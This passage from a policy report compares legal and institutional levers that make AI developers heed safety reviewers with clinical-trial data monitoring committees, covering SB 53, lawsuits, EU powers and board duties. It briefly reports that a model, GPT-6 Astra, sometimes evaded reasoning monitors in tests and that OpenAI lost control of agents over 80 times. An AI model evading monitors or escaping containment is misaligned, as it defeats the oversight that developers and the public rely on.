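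SB 53's whistleblower protections may help reviewers more than its reporting rules do. They cover employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, which should include the SAG's members. These employees can report to the attorney general if they reasonably believe the company has broken the law, or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" from a catastrophic risk. The company may not punish them for reporting or use a contract to stop them. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and share its reports with their directors at least once a quarter.

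An AI reviewer in California may be better protected than a member of a trial's data monitoring committee (DMC), who risks a lawsuit by speaking out. But the protection covers employees, so it probably leaves out the outside assessors now working inside OpenAI. It also covers only reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people within the company. The three researchers whom OpenAI fired in October 2026 had been in contact with outside experts, who are not among those recipients.

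### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public test of SB 53 came about five weeks after it took effect, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Sam Altman said it was the first model to reach the High level for cybersecurity under the company's Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, then accused OpenAI of breaking the law.

*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports the Midas Project's claim and OpenAI's response. According to the Midas Project, OpenAI's framework required special safeguards to prevent any model at the High level in cybersecurity from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The group said OpenAI did not appear to have put those safeguards in place before the release. If so, OpenAI had failed to follow its own framework, which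 SB 53 had made binding.

OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, though it admitted the wording was "ambiguous". It said the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model combined High cybersecurity skills with long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work independently for long periods. It had explained this in the safety report published with the model. OpenAI said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in indirect tests, and that internal experts, including the SAG, had confirmed this.

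The Midas Project doubted that OpenAI could know. An earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, and OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive test. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said the rule didn't look ambiguous anyway.

Outsiders can't easily judge whether the model had long-range autonomy, but the Midas Project has the stronger case on the rule's wording. If the rule was unclear, OpenAI could have amended it before the release. Instead, it published its interpretation in the same report that announced the model's test results. A promise only weakly binds a company that can decide what it means just when it becomes inconvenient.

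The dispute also shows how a law like SB 53 can make reviewers' advice matter legally. Because the SAG had agreed that the model lacked autonomy, OpenAI could cite the group in its defence. If the SAG had found the opposite, the release would have been much harder to defend. Leaders therefore have a legal reason to take an unfavourable finding seriously, but they also have a reason to want a favourable one, and at OpenAI they appoint the SAG's members.

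The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating. Ten months later, the complaint appears to have led to no penalty, settlement or ruling.

### Why a company might promise less

A law that enforces a company's own promises can discourage it from making cautious ones. Suppose one developer promises that outside experts will test every model for four weeks before release, and another says only that it may consult outside experts. If both release a model without any outside testing, the first has broken SB 53 and could owe $1 million, while the second has not broken the law. A lawyer would therefore advise the first developer to change "will" to "may" in its promise.

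Critics think OpenAI has done something like this. In May 2026 it published its Frontier Governance Framework, which it describes as its framework under SB 53 and a public summary of the one it needs for the EU's Code of Practice. The document is "designed to meet the baseline legal requirements". The Preparedness Framework still describes OpenAI's own approach, including practices that go beyond the law.

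Not For Private Gain calls the new document a "watered-down version" of the Preparedness Framework. The new document omits the framework's promise to halt development of a model that reaches the Critical level. It says OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" from outside experts, whereas the framework commits the company to working with outside testers. The framework also covers models that OpenAI uses only internally, while the new document covers them only in some cases, where a model might get around human oversight.

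The campaigners also object that the new document doesn't give the SAG responsibility for deciding whether a model has crossed a danger threshold or whether its safeguards are sufficient. The document does, however, call for the SAG's recommendations to inform OpenAI's written justification for accepting a model's risks, "as available and appropriate". An attorney general who obtained that justification might learn that the SAG had objected. But if OpenAI wanted to leave the objection out, it could argue that including it wasn't appropriate.

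In other ways the new framework is broader. It applies to harms involving more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, far below the Preparedness Framework's thresholds. It also covers two more kinds of risk, harmful manipulation and loss of control. "Watered-down" therefore fairly describes what OpenAI must do when a model is dangerous, but not the range of dangers it must consider.

When OpenAI (2026) published its new framework, it said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks. OpenAI has not withdrawn its stronger promises, but it has kept them out of the new framework, which it presents as legally binding. If the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute arose today, the attorney general would first have to show that a breach of the Preparedness Framework still counted as a violation of SB 53. The new framework refers readers to the Preparedness Framework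 for details of who decides on releases, which might help the attorney general's case.

SB 53 offers some protection against empty promises. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. OpenAI could therefore break the law by telling the public that it follows its Preparedness Framework while ignoring it.

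Even the weaker promises have led to disputes. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that the Midas Project accused OpenAI in September 2026 of at least three further or continuing violations. The new framework sorts models into risk tiers one to three, but OpenAI had published no tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. It had assessed them under the Preparedness Framework, which has no category for loss of control. OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied with the law.

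This complaint depends on how much OpenAI promised in its framework. OpenAI says it will estimate risks with the tiers "where appropriate and practicable", document the results and publish "details" of its assessments. It never plainly says it will publish a tier for every model. A court could decide that OpenAI complied without publishing the tiers, but their absence leaves outsiders without useful information. For loss of control, tier two includes the ability to reliably evade monitors that read a model's reasoning. Astra sometimes evaded such monitors in tests, and the public can't tell whether OpenAI thought Astra had reached tier two.

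A $1 million penalty gives OpenAI little reason either to weaken its promises or to keep them, because it is about a millionth of the $852 billion at which investors valued the company in March 2026. A larger penalty would strengthen both incentives. Medicine avoids much of this problem by requiring review in advance. A sponsor writes its own trial protocol, but FDA and the ethics boards review it before the trial begins, and a sponsor that promised too little might not be allowed to start.

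### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in under older laws. The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, broke its own internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that it couldn't contain its models.

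The state wants court orders to stop these practices and make the defendants surrender any profits from them. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reported that the state also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the unfair competition law. That is much less per violation than SB 53 allows, although a court might count many more violations. The orders could matter more than the money, because a judge could require OpenAI to change how it tests and monitors its models.

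OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit seemed to single out the company for a problem every major AI developer had identified. He pointed to the detailed reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had added since July (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The state's claims remain allegations.

The dispute has shown how little an attorney general can see from outside. The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced a demand for information at the end of September. By the state's account, OpenAI responded with public material, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI did admit to investigators that it had lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing, though it had publicly disclosed only 27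 such incidents. FDA receives safety reports and conducts inspections, so it would already have some information before making such a demand.

California is trying to build its own expertise. In early 2026, The Standard's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* reported that Attorney General Rob Bonta's office was setting up an AI oversight program and had told OpenAI of its "ongoing interest" in the company's safety work. The state has yet to settle many details of how it will apply SB 53. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, that how California implements the law will affect AI governance well beyond the state.

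### New York and the federal challenge to state laws

New York's RAISE Act will do little to help reviewers directly. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned large developers from releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Under that rule, the SAG's objection in the invented case would have been direct evidence of a violation, whatever OpenAI had promised in its framework. The amended act dropped the ban and, much as California's law does, requires developers to publish and follow their own frameworks.

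California took a similar path. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, that would have restricted the release of models posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm, then signed the narrower SB 53. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that lobbying by technology companies had weakened SB 53 as well. Developers reasonably worried about a ban based on such a vague standard, but without a ban the states depend on what each company chooses to promise.

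The amended RAISE Act is stricter than SB 53 in some respects. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident and can face penalties of up to $3 million for each repeat violation. The act also creates an office within New York's Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers, which may give the state something closer to a specialist regulator. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts Illinois as a third state with a law on developers' safety frameworks and incident reports.

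The federal government has tried to limit state AI laws but has not so far displaced SB 53 or the RAISE Act. In September 2025, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) opened an inquiry into whether it could override state AI laws. California Attorney General Bonta and 23 other attorneys general objected, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC's Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (2025). That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, and Congress does not appear to have passed a law overriding either one.

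Federal oversight of developers is still mostly voluntary. In October 2026, Duball reported in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that companies were starting to adopt a self-regulatory safety framework that Trump had laid out, and that a Federal Trade Commission investigation of OpenAI and other developers seemed likely to escalate. In *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI proposes a national law built on the state laws. Its value to reviewers would depend on whether Congress kept the states' duties or replaced them with weaker ones.

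### What the European Union can do

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. If the European Commission has reason for concern, it can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can then ask the developer to add safeguards, or to "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model".

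The Commission can fine a developer that ignores such a request up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the limit would be €1.2 billion, more than Pfizer had spent on torcetrapib. Of the laws now in force, the AI Act comes closest to giving a regulator the power that FDA has over a trial. In the invented case, the Commission could order a restriction much like the one the SAG had wanted, without first proving that OpenAI had broken its own framework.

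But the Commission would be enforcing its own view of the risk, as FDA does when it halts a trial. It also doesn't approve models before release, so it might not act until a model had been on sale for months. The act lets a panel of independent scientists alert the Commission's AI Office to a dangerous model, but the Commission decides how to respond. There appears to be no public case of the Commission forcing a developer to restrict or withdraw a model under these powers, which took effect only in August 2026.

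The Code of Practice adds detail to the act's general requirements. It is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the act. In August 2025 OpenAI (2025) told California's governor that it intended to sign, and asked the state to avoid rules that duplicated or conflicted with the code. Anthropic and Google also signed, while Meta refused.

Signatories must report to the AI Office on each model, explaining why they consider its risks acceptable, how they decided to go ahead, and whether and how outside evaluators' input informed that decision. This is the closest any of these instruments comes to requiring companies to account for reviewers' advice. It covers outside evaluators more clearly than internal groups like the SAG, and it requires only an explanation. Still, a company that had rejected an outside evaluator's warning would find it hard to give the AI Office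 an honest account without mentioning the warning.

The code also leaves signatories to set their own criteria for acceptable risk and judge their models against them, so a developer could choose lenient ones. The difference from SB 53 is that the Commission can challenge the criteria themselves, as well as a failure to follow them.

### The power to halt a release at OpenAI

OpenAI made its agreements with California and Delaware as part of its restructuring in October 2025. Its business became a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose as well as shareholders. The nonprofit that had controlled the business needed the two states' attorneys general to allow the change, and they obtained 20 concessions in return.

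One gives the SSC the job of "overseeing and reviewing the safety and security processes and practices" for developing and releasing models. Another lets it require safeguards, including halting a release. On safety and security matters, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that advanced AI benefits humanity, not shareholders' financial interests.

In the invented case, the SSC could order OpenAI to limit the model to vetted laboratories before anyone else used it. None of the laws above gives that power to a body that reviews models for the company. Zico Kolter, the SSC's chair, has testified that the committee formally asked for two delays and met no resistance.

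OpenAI has not published the contract that gives the SSC a right to approve the company's actions on safety, or the nonprofit board's resolution defining the committee's authority. Outsiders therefore don't know which decisions count as "safety and security". They also don't know whether the committee must approve every major release or has to step in on its own initiative.

Not For Private Gain reviewed the agreements point by point in September 2026. It rated OpenAI compliant on the SSC's power to halt releases based on Kolter's testimony, but could only presume that the approval right remained. It judged three commitments potentially broken: that directors put the mission first on safety, that the company give the nonprofit enough staff and resources, and that a majority of the company's directors be independent.

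The concern about staff is the most relevant to reviewers. The SSC's members work part-time, and the campaigners found no public evidence that the nonprofit had dedicated staff to help them oversee the company. A committee without its own staff has to rely on the company for the facts it needs to challenge the company. The agreements also let the attorneys general hire experts at the nonprofit's expense, but it isn't known whether they have done so.

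Independence is also a problem. In September, all of the nonprofit's ten directors except Kolter also sat on the company's board, and six of the ten had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. The agreements required a second nonprofit-only director by late October. Paul Christiano's appointment to the SSC in September may have met that requirement, if he sits only on the nonprofit's board.

The assessment comes from critics of the restructuring. One of them, Calvin, had also rejected OpenAI's defence of GPT-5.3-Codex. The critics are open about how much they had to assume. OpenAI does not appear to have answered them publicly, although it could settle several points by publishing the contract and the board's resolution.

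The agreements don't seem to close the gap that OpenAI's framework leaves between the SAG and the SSC. No commitment on the campaigners' list requires OpenAI to tell the SSC when the chief executive rejects the SAG's advice.

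## Can lawsuits make a company heed its own reviewers?

Lawsuits can make rejecting a safety warning expensive, but usually only years later, after someone has been hurt. No court appears to have made an AI developer pay for refusing its reviewers' advice, and patients don't seem to have won such a case against a trial sponsor. The clearest court decision about a sponsor that disregarded its data monitoring committee (DMC) came in a suit by investors.

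### How a rejected warning becomes evidence

Suppose that in the invented OpenAI case, the chief executive releases the model to everyone, although the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) wanted to limit it to vetted laboratories. A user gets past the model's refusals, makes a biological weapon and kills people, and their families sue. To prove negligence, the families must show that OpenAI took less care than a reasonable company would have, and that this caused the deaths. The SAG's written advice helps them prove the lack of care, because it shows that OpenAI knew of the danger and had a safer option.

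In 1947, the American judge Learned Hand reasoned that reasonable care requires taking a precaution if it costs less than the harm it would prevent multiplied by the probability of that harm. Suppose limiting the model for two months would have cost OpenAI $50 million, and the SAG had estimated a one-in-a-thousand chance of an attack doing $200 billion of damage. The expected harm is $200 million, four times the cost of limiting the model. Without the SAG's estimate, OpenAI could more easily argue that nobody had foreseen the risk.

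The advice matters even more for punitive damages, which courts award to punish a defendant rather than compensate a victim. In California, families can get them by showing, with clear and convincing evidence, that the defendant consciously disregarded other people's safety. If the defendant is a company, an officer, director or managing agent must have authorized or approved the conduct, or been personally at fault. A warning that reached only a junior engineer might not be enough. The SAG's advice goes to the chief executive, so the families would know who had rejected it.

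The chief executive could still argue that they had considered the advice and honestly believed monitoring would catch the few dangerous users. A wrong decision made in good faith isn't conscious disregard. A written explanation from the time of release would support this defence, so the threat of a lawsuit gives leaders a reason to answer their reviewers properly even when they reject the advice.

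### Why patients rarely have a case to bring

A family suing over the invented heart failure trial would have the DMC's letter advising the company to stop, but would struggle to prove that the drug killed their relative. When the committee wrote, 190 patients on the drug had died, compared with 150 on placebo. If the drug caused the 40 extra deaths, it accounted for about 21% of the deaths among patients taking it. Civil courts generally require proof that the drug more likely than not caused the particular death. Many American courts therefore look for at least a doubling of the risk when statistics are the only evidence.

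Even in the torcetrapib trial, with 82 deaths on the drug and 51 without it, the drug would account for about 38% of the deaths among those taking it. That is below the 50% a family would generally have to exceed to show that the drug more likely than not caused a particular death. A DMC can therefore have good reason to stop a trial long before any single family could win in court.

Internal documents can lead a drug maker to pay large sums even when causation is hard to prove. This happened to Merck, although it had not refused a DMC's advice. In 2005, a Texas jury awarded $253 million, including $229 million in punitive damages, to the widow of a man who had taken Merck's painkiller Vioxx. The jury had seen internal documents about the drug's risks to the heart. An appeals court threw out the award in 2008 because it found no adequate evidence that Vioxx had caused the death. By then Merck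 had agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle thousands of other claims.

In the investors' case, Orexigen had published favourable early results from the LIGHT trial against its DMC's advice. Shareholders claimed that the company misled them by promoting those results without disclosing that later data had undercut them. In *Khoja v. Orexigen Therapeutics* (2018), a federal appeals court revived part of the suit, holding that a company that promotes good news must also disclose facts that make the news misleading. The ruling let the claim proceed but did not find Orexigen liable. It concerned misleading statements, so it would not have helped investors if the company had refused the committee's advice and said nothing.

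### Who protects the committee's members

DMC members can be sued too, by patients or investors who think they stopped a trial too late or too early. As Fleming and colleagues explain, members aren't employees of the sponsor, so the sponsor's liability cover typically excludes them unless their contracts provide for it. Many universities also treat work for an industry trial as outside a member's job. Members therefore need an indemnity, a promise by the sponsor to pay their legal costs and any damages. Sponsors increasingly agree to one, but very often only when members ask.

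Fleming and colleagues offer model wording under which a member loses this protection only if a court finds gross negligence, wilful misconduct or fraud. Ordinary negligence would be too low a threshold, because a patient's lawyer could allege it after almost any death. In trials sponsored by the US National Institutes of Health, a federal spending law forbids the government to indemnify outsiders, so members have to seek indemnity from their own institutions or the trial's coordinating centre.

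The model indemnity wording does not cover claims by the sponsor itself. If a member publicly criticized a sponsor for ignoring the committee and the sponsor sued them for breaking confidentiality, the member would have to pay for their own defence. The indemnity lets members give unwelcome advice, but it does little to protect those who want to tell the public that the sponsor refused it.

The SAG's members are better protected in one respect, because California requires employers to cover losses that employees suffer in doing their jobs. Outside assessors, like DMC members, depend on their contracts for that protection.

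### The claim that Altman rejected a request for more testing

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. Adam had confided in ChatGPT for months. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, told Fortune (2025) that the case would be about whether the company had "rushed a dangerous version of ChatGPT to market".

Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint* alleges that Altman moved the launch of the GPT-4o model forward to May 13, 2024, one day before a Google event, and that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing into a week. It also alleges that Altman "personally overruled" safety staff who asked for more time to look for ways the model could cause harm. If the Raines can prove this, they will have an example of a chief executive refusing a safety request, which public records almost never contain.

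The complaint doesn't identify the staff or explain how the lawyers know about the refusal. It attributes the one-week figure to news reports. It also quotes an OpenAI employee who said colleagues had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe, and that "we basically failed at the process." These remarks support the claim that OpenAI rushed, but don't show that Altman rejected a specific request.

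The Raines must also connect the short review to Adam's death eleven months later. Their best evidence comes from OpenAI's later safety report on GPT-5. On a test of how it handled requests for self-harm instructions, GPT-4o scored 100% when testers asked single questions but 73.5% in longer conversations. The Raines infer in their complaint that OpenAI relied almost entirely on single questions before the launch. A longer review might have exposed the weakness, but only if testers had tried long conversations. OpenAI also changed its rules on self-harm in February 2025, and a jury might blame that change more than the rushed launch.

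*OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide* (Kang, 2025) reported OpenAI's argument that Adam's misuse of ChatGPT had caused his actions. OpenAI also said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. Edelson replied that OpenAI's defense ignored the evidence of rushed testing, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit*. OpenAI (2025) said that the original complaint had quoted selectively from Adam's chats, and that the company had given the court the transcripts for context.

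Other families have made similar claims. Seven suits filed in November 2025 alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was manipulative and too eager to agree with users, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025). Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) and *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) both repeat the allegation that Altman "personally overruled" the safety team. The near-identical wording suggests that the lawyers are sharing the allegation, so the repetition doesn't make it more likely to be true.

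Some plaintiffs have sued OpenAI over violence by ChatGPT users. The *Elizabeth Mall complaint* (2026), about a shooting at Florida State University, alleges that OpenAI had reduced its safety testing beforehand. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that, in a suit over the same shooting, OpenAI argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone. Field (2026) reported in *OpenAI Sued Over ChatGPT Role In Canada School Shooting* that seven families of victims of a Canadian shooting allege that OpenAI decided not to alert police to the attacker's conversations with ChatGPT. That claim comes closer to alleging a refusal than a complaint about testing does, because it concerns a decision about a particular person.

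### Where the cases stood in December 2026

None of these suits appears to have reached a verdict. In February 2026, a San Francisco court grouped twelve of them under one judge, according to The National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). By December 1 there were 33, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). In mid-October, the advocacy organization Tech Justice Law had filed four suits that it expected to join the group, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). Eight states sued OpenAI separately that week.

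The judge, Ethan Schulman, still has to decide whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI says it is a service, which would put it beyond the strict rules on defective products. The families say it is a product with a dangerous design. If OpenAI wins on this point, the families can still argue negligence, where evidence of ignored warnings would matter more.

The families may obtain internal documents before any verdict, because each side in an American lawsuit can demand relevant ones from the other, a process called discovery. A chief executive who rejects a safety warning now has to expect that a family's lawyer may read it. The National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) expected the families to seek OpenAI's internal safety evaluations and records of its attempts to make the model misbehave. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers,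 warns that companies can win on the law and still face pressure to settle and extensive discovery into their testing.

The damages are less of a threat. The US Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation. If all 33 suits succeeded, and each brought $20 million in compensation and nine times as much in punitive damages, OpenAI would owe $6.6 billion, less than 1% of its March 2026 valuation. That would be a significant loss, but a leader who thought a delay would let Google take the market might still accept the risk.

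### What directors have to do about safety

Shareholders can also sue a company's directors for failing in their duty to oversee it. OpenAI's business and Anthropic are Delaware companies, and Delaware's courts developed this duty in a 1996 case about the health care company Caremark. Shareholders usually bring the claim on the company's behalf, so any damages go to the company. They must show the directors made no good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting serious problems, or had one and consciously ignored its warnings. The judge in Caremark called this "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" to win on.

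For more than twenty years, judges dismissed nearly all such claims. Then, in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), Delaware's Supreme Court let one proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. Managers had received test results showing listeria, a dangerous bacterium, but the board had no food safety committee and no regular time to discuss the subject. The court expected the board to monitor food safety directly because it was "mission critical" for a company that sold only ice cream.

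Two years later, a Delaware judge applied the same reasoning to Boeing after two crashes of its 737 MAX killed 346 people. Boeing's board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and did not require managers to report safety problems to it. According to the ruling, the directors treated the first crash mainly as a public relations problem. The case settled for $237.5 million, which the directors' insurers paid.

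A case about the drug company Clovis Oncology is closer to trial monitoring. In 2019, a Delaware judge refused to dismiss a claim that its directors had ignored signs that managers were overstating a cancer drug's results. The managers were allegedly counting tumour responses that later scans had not confirmed, although the trial's protocol required confirmation. The ruling suggests that directors risk personal liability if they learn of a serious breach of a trial's rules and do nothing, though nobody claimed that Clovis had refused advice from a data monitoring committee.

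None of these cases requires directors to follow safety advice. A board that reads the SAG's objection, questions the chief executive and approves the release in good faith has done what Delaware law requires, even if the release turns out terribly. Directors are much more legally exposed if they never hear about the objection because they never asked for such reports. OpenAI's framework doesn't require the chief executive to tell the board's safety committee about rejected advice, and shareholders could compare this with Boeing. Anthropic's directors learn of release decisions, so it would be harder for them to claim ignorance after a bad one.

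In a 2023 case about McDonald's, a Delaware judge held that officers have their own duty to report serious warning signs to their superiors or the board. A chief executive who hid the SAG's objection from OpenAI's directors might therefore breach a duty to the company, even if OpenAI's framework allowed it.

Boards also have wide freedom to take lawful business risks, but they may not knowingly let the company break the law. California's SB 53 could therefore matter beyond its small penalties. If directors knowingly let a developer release a model without the safeguards its framework promises, shareholders can accuse them of tolerating a breach of the law, which is much easier to challenge in court than a bad business decision.

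### What changed when Anthropic sold shares

Anthropic's October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public exposed the company to a new legal risk. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue over a materially false or misleading statement in the document that registers the shares. They don't have to prove the company meant to deceive them. Directors and the banks that sold the shares are liable too, unless they can show they investigated with reasonable care.

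Total damages can't exceed the price of the shares offered. According to the Associated Press, Anthropic's base offering raised about $81 billion, so its theoretical exposure is tens of thousands of times a single $1 million penalty under SB 53. But investors can recover only if they lose money. By December 4 the shares were about 45% above the offer price, according to Fortune, so investors who bought in the offering and kept their shares had no loss to claim.

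Later statements fall under a broader fraud rule, Rule 10b-5, which requires proof that the company intended to deceive investors or was reckless about whether it did. An internal warning that contradicts a public statement is some of the best evidence of intent or recklessness that investors can find.

Companies often express safety claims as opinions, such as a belief that a model's risks are acceptable. In *Omnicare* (2015), a section 11 case, the US Supreme Court explained when an honest opinion can still mislead. A company that says it believes its conduct is lawful may mislead investors if its lawyers have advised the opposite. But it doesn't have to mention that one junior lawyer had doubts if six senior colleagues approved. By analogy, a developer that called a model safe after its formal review group had advised against release would be in much more legal trouble than one that had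 left out a single engineer's worries. Giving reviewers a formal role therefore makes it harder for a company to leave their objections out of its safety claims.

However, a company can avoid much of this risk by saying less. In *Macquarie* (2024), the Supreme Court held that investors can't use Rule 10b-5 to sue over silence alone. The silence has to make something the company said misleading. Anthropic could reject a reviewer's advice and keep quiet about it, as long as nothing it had said gave investors the wrong impression. That is easier for a company that publishes little about safety than for one that publishes long Risk Reports.

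Securities law also protects investors, whose interests can differ from the public's. If Anthropic released a dangerous model against its reviewers' advice and it sold well, the shares might rise, and nobody would have a claim until the danger became public. Still, Anthropic's public shareholders have almost no say in choosing its directors, so the right to sue is one of the few ways they can pressure its leaders.

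### Harms that come too late or cost too much

Adam Raine died in April 2025. Sixteen months later, Judge Schulman was still approving the lawyers who would lead the families' cases, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). By then OpenAI was about to release GPT-6 Astra. A verdict on the GPT-4o launch may influence how leaders treat later warnings, but it will come many models too late to affect the launch itself.

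Suing before anyone is hurt is harder still. Lawyers interviewed for Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon* doubted that people could get a court to block AI development to prevent a future catastrophe. American federal courts generally require a concrete or imminent injury, and a reviewer's estimate of a small risk to everyone does not meet that requirement.

The largest harms would also exceed what any company could pay. Suppose a release has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $10 billion, so a precaution costing $2 billion would be well worth it for society. But a company worth $852 billion can't lose more than that, so its expected loss is about $0.85 billion. Its shareholders would be better off without the precaution, even if courts worked perfectly.

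In 2024, the American law professor Gabriel Weil proposed that courts award extra punitive damages when an AI system has caused limited harm but could easily have caused a catastrophe. Companies would then pay for the risk of a disaster before one occurred, since the damages from an actual disaster could exceed what they are able to pay. However, courts would have to estimate the probability of disasters that never happened, and current limits on punitive damages would restrict the awards.

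Weil also wanted developers to carry liability insurance. An insurer that would have to pay for an accident has good reason to ask whether the developer follows its reviewers' advice, and can charge more or refuse cover if it doesn't. Unlike a court, it can do this before the release. But insurers can only cover losses they can afford. In October 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, though one person disputed the figure. That is tiny compared with the harms OpenAI's framework is meant to prevent.

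Insurance can also weaken the threat of a lawsuit, as it did for Boeing's directors, whose insurers paid their settlement. California limits this by barring insurers from covering punitive damages or harm the company caused wilfully. A company that knowingly ignored its reviewers might therefore have to pay those damages itself.

### Whether reviewers will write less

If written warnings become evidence, a company's lawyers may tell reviewers to put fewer of them in writing. Google's recent cases show this worry is realistic. In a suit by Epic Games, a federal judge found in 2023 that Google had failed to preserve employees' chats, and let jurors infer that the missing messages would have hurt its case. The US Justice Department separately accused Google of training employees to copy lawyers into sensitive emails so it could keep them secret.

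A SAG member who expects a hostile lawyer to read every sentence might replace "this could kill thousands of people" with "some residual risk remains", and the chief executive would then get a weaker warning. A company could also avoid asking for advice at all, since it's harder to prove that leaders consciously disregarded a danger that nobody had described to them.

Staying ignorant has legal risks too. Failing to test a dangerous product can be negligent, and directors who set up no way to hear about safety problems are the most exposed under Delaware law. DMCs keep minutes of their closed meetings even though FDA can ask for them after a trial, which shows that people can keep frank records while expecting outsiders to read them. But DMC members come from outside the company, so they have less reason than the SAG's members to fear displeasing it.

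Copying in a lawyer offers less protection than companies may hope. Legal privilege covers confidential communications made to get legal advice, but not the facts in them or ordinary business advice, so it wouldn't hide that testers got past the invented model's refusals in 6 of 200 attempts. A company that relies in court on its reviewers' approval may also have to hand over their objections. OpenAI publicly cited the SAG's view when it defended the release of GPT-5.3-Codex. If it did the same in a lawsuit, it would have trouble keeping the group's other advice on that model secret.

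Congress has given hospitals stronger protection. Since 2005, the reports they prepare for registered patient safety organizations have generally been privileged, while patients' medical records remain available to courts. Protecting everything AI reviewers write in the same way would encourage frankness, but it would also remove the evidence that makes refusing their advice risky. A narrower rule could protect their drafts and discussions but leave the final recommendation, and the leaders' answer to it, open to discovery. Reviewers could then argue freely among themselves, but they would still write the recommendation knowing that a jury might read it.

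## How much weight does advice carry when nobody can enforce it?

Advice that nobody can enforce often carries a good deal of weight, especially when following it takes little money or effort or when a disaster is still in the news. Recipients seem much more willing to refuse or stall when it takes a lot of money or effort and few people are watching. The best evidence comes from four bodies whose advice leaves a public record: the US boards for transport accidents and for nuclear weapons sites, FDA's committees of outside experts, and the board that reviews Meta's decisions about what people may post.

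### Transport accidents

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates American transport accidents and recommends ways to prevent more, but it can't compel anyone to act. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation § 1135*, the Secretary of Transportation must reply to each recommendation within 90 days, stating whether the department will adopt all, part or none of it. The Secretary must give reasons for any refusal, and the NTSB publishes the reply. The Department of Transportation's *DOT Order 2000.2* (2026) shortens the deadline to 30 days for urgent recommendations. Section 1135 sets no penalty for refusing, and it doesn't require companies or state governments to reply.

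According to the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*, recipients have carried out 82% of the more than 13,000 recommendations that the NTSB has closed since 1967. The report lists 113 closed as acceptable and 12 as unacceptable in 2025, an acceptance rate of 90%. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendations* page, updated in August 2026, lists 67 and 9 for the same year, or 88%. According to both sources, these figures count closures by recipient, so it isn't clear why they differ, but the rates are almost the same.

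These rates leave out every recommendation that is still open. At the end of 2025, the NTSB had 197 open recommendations with responses it considered unacceptable from federal transport agencies and the Coast Guard. An agency's refusal doesn't lower the 82% rate until the NTSB gives up and closes the recommendation.

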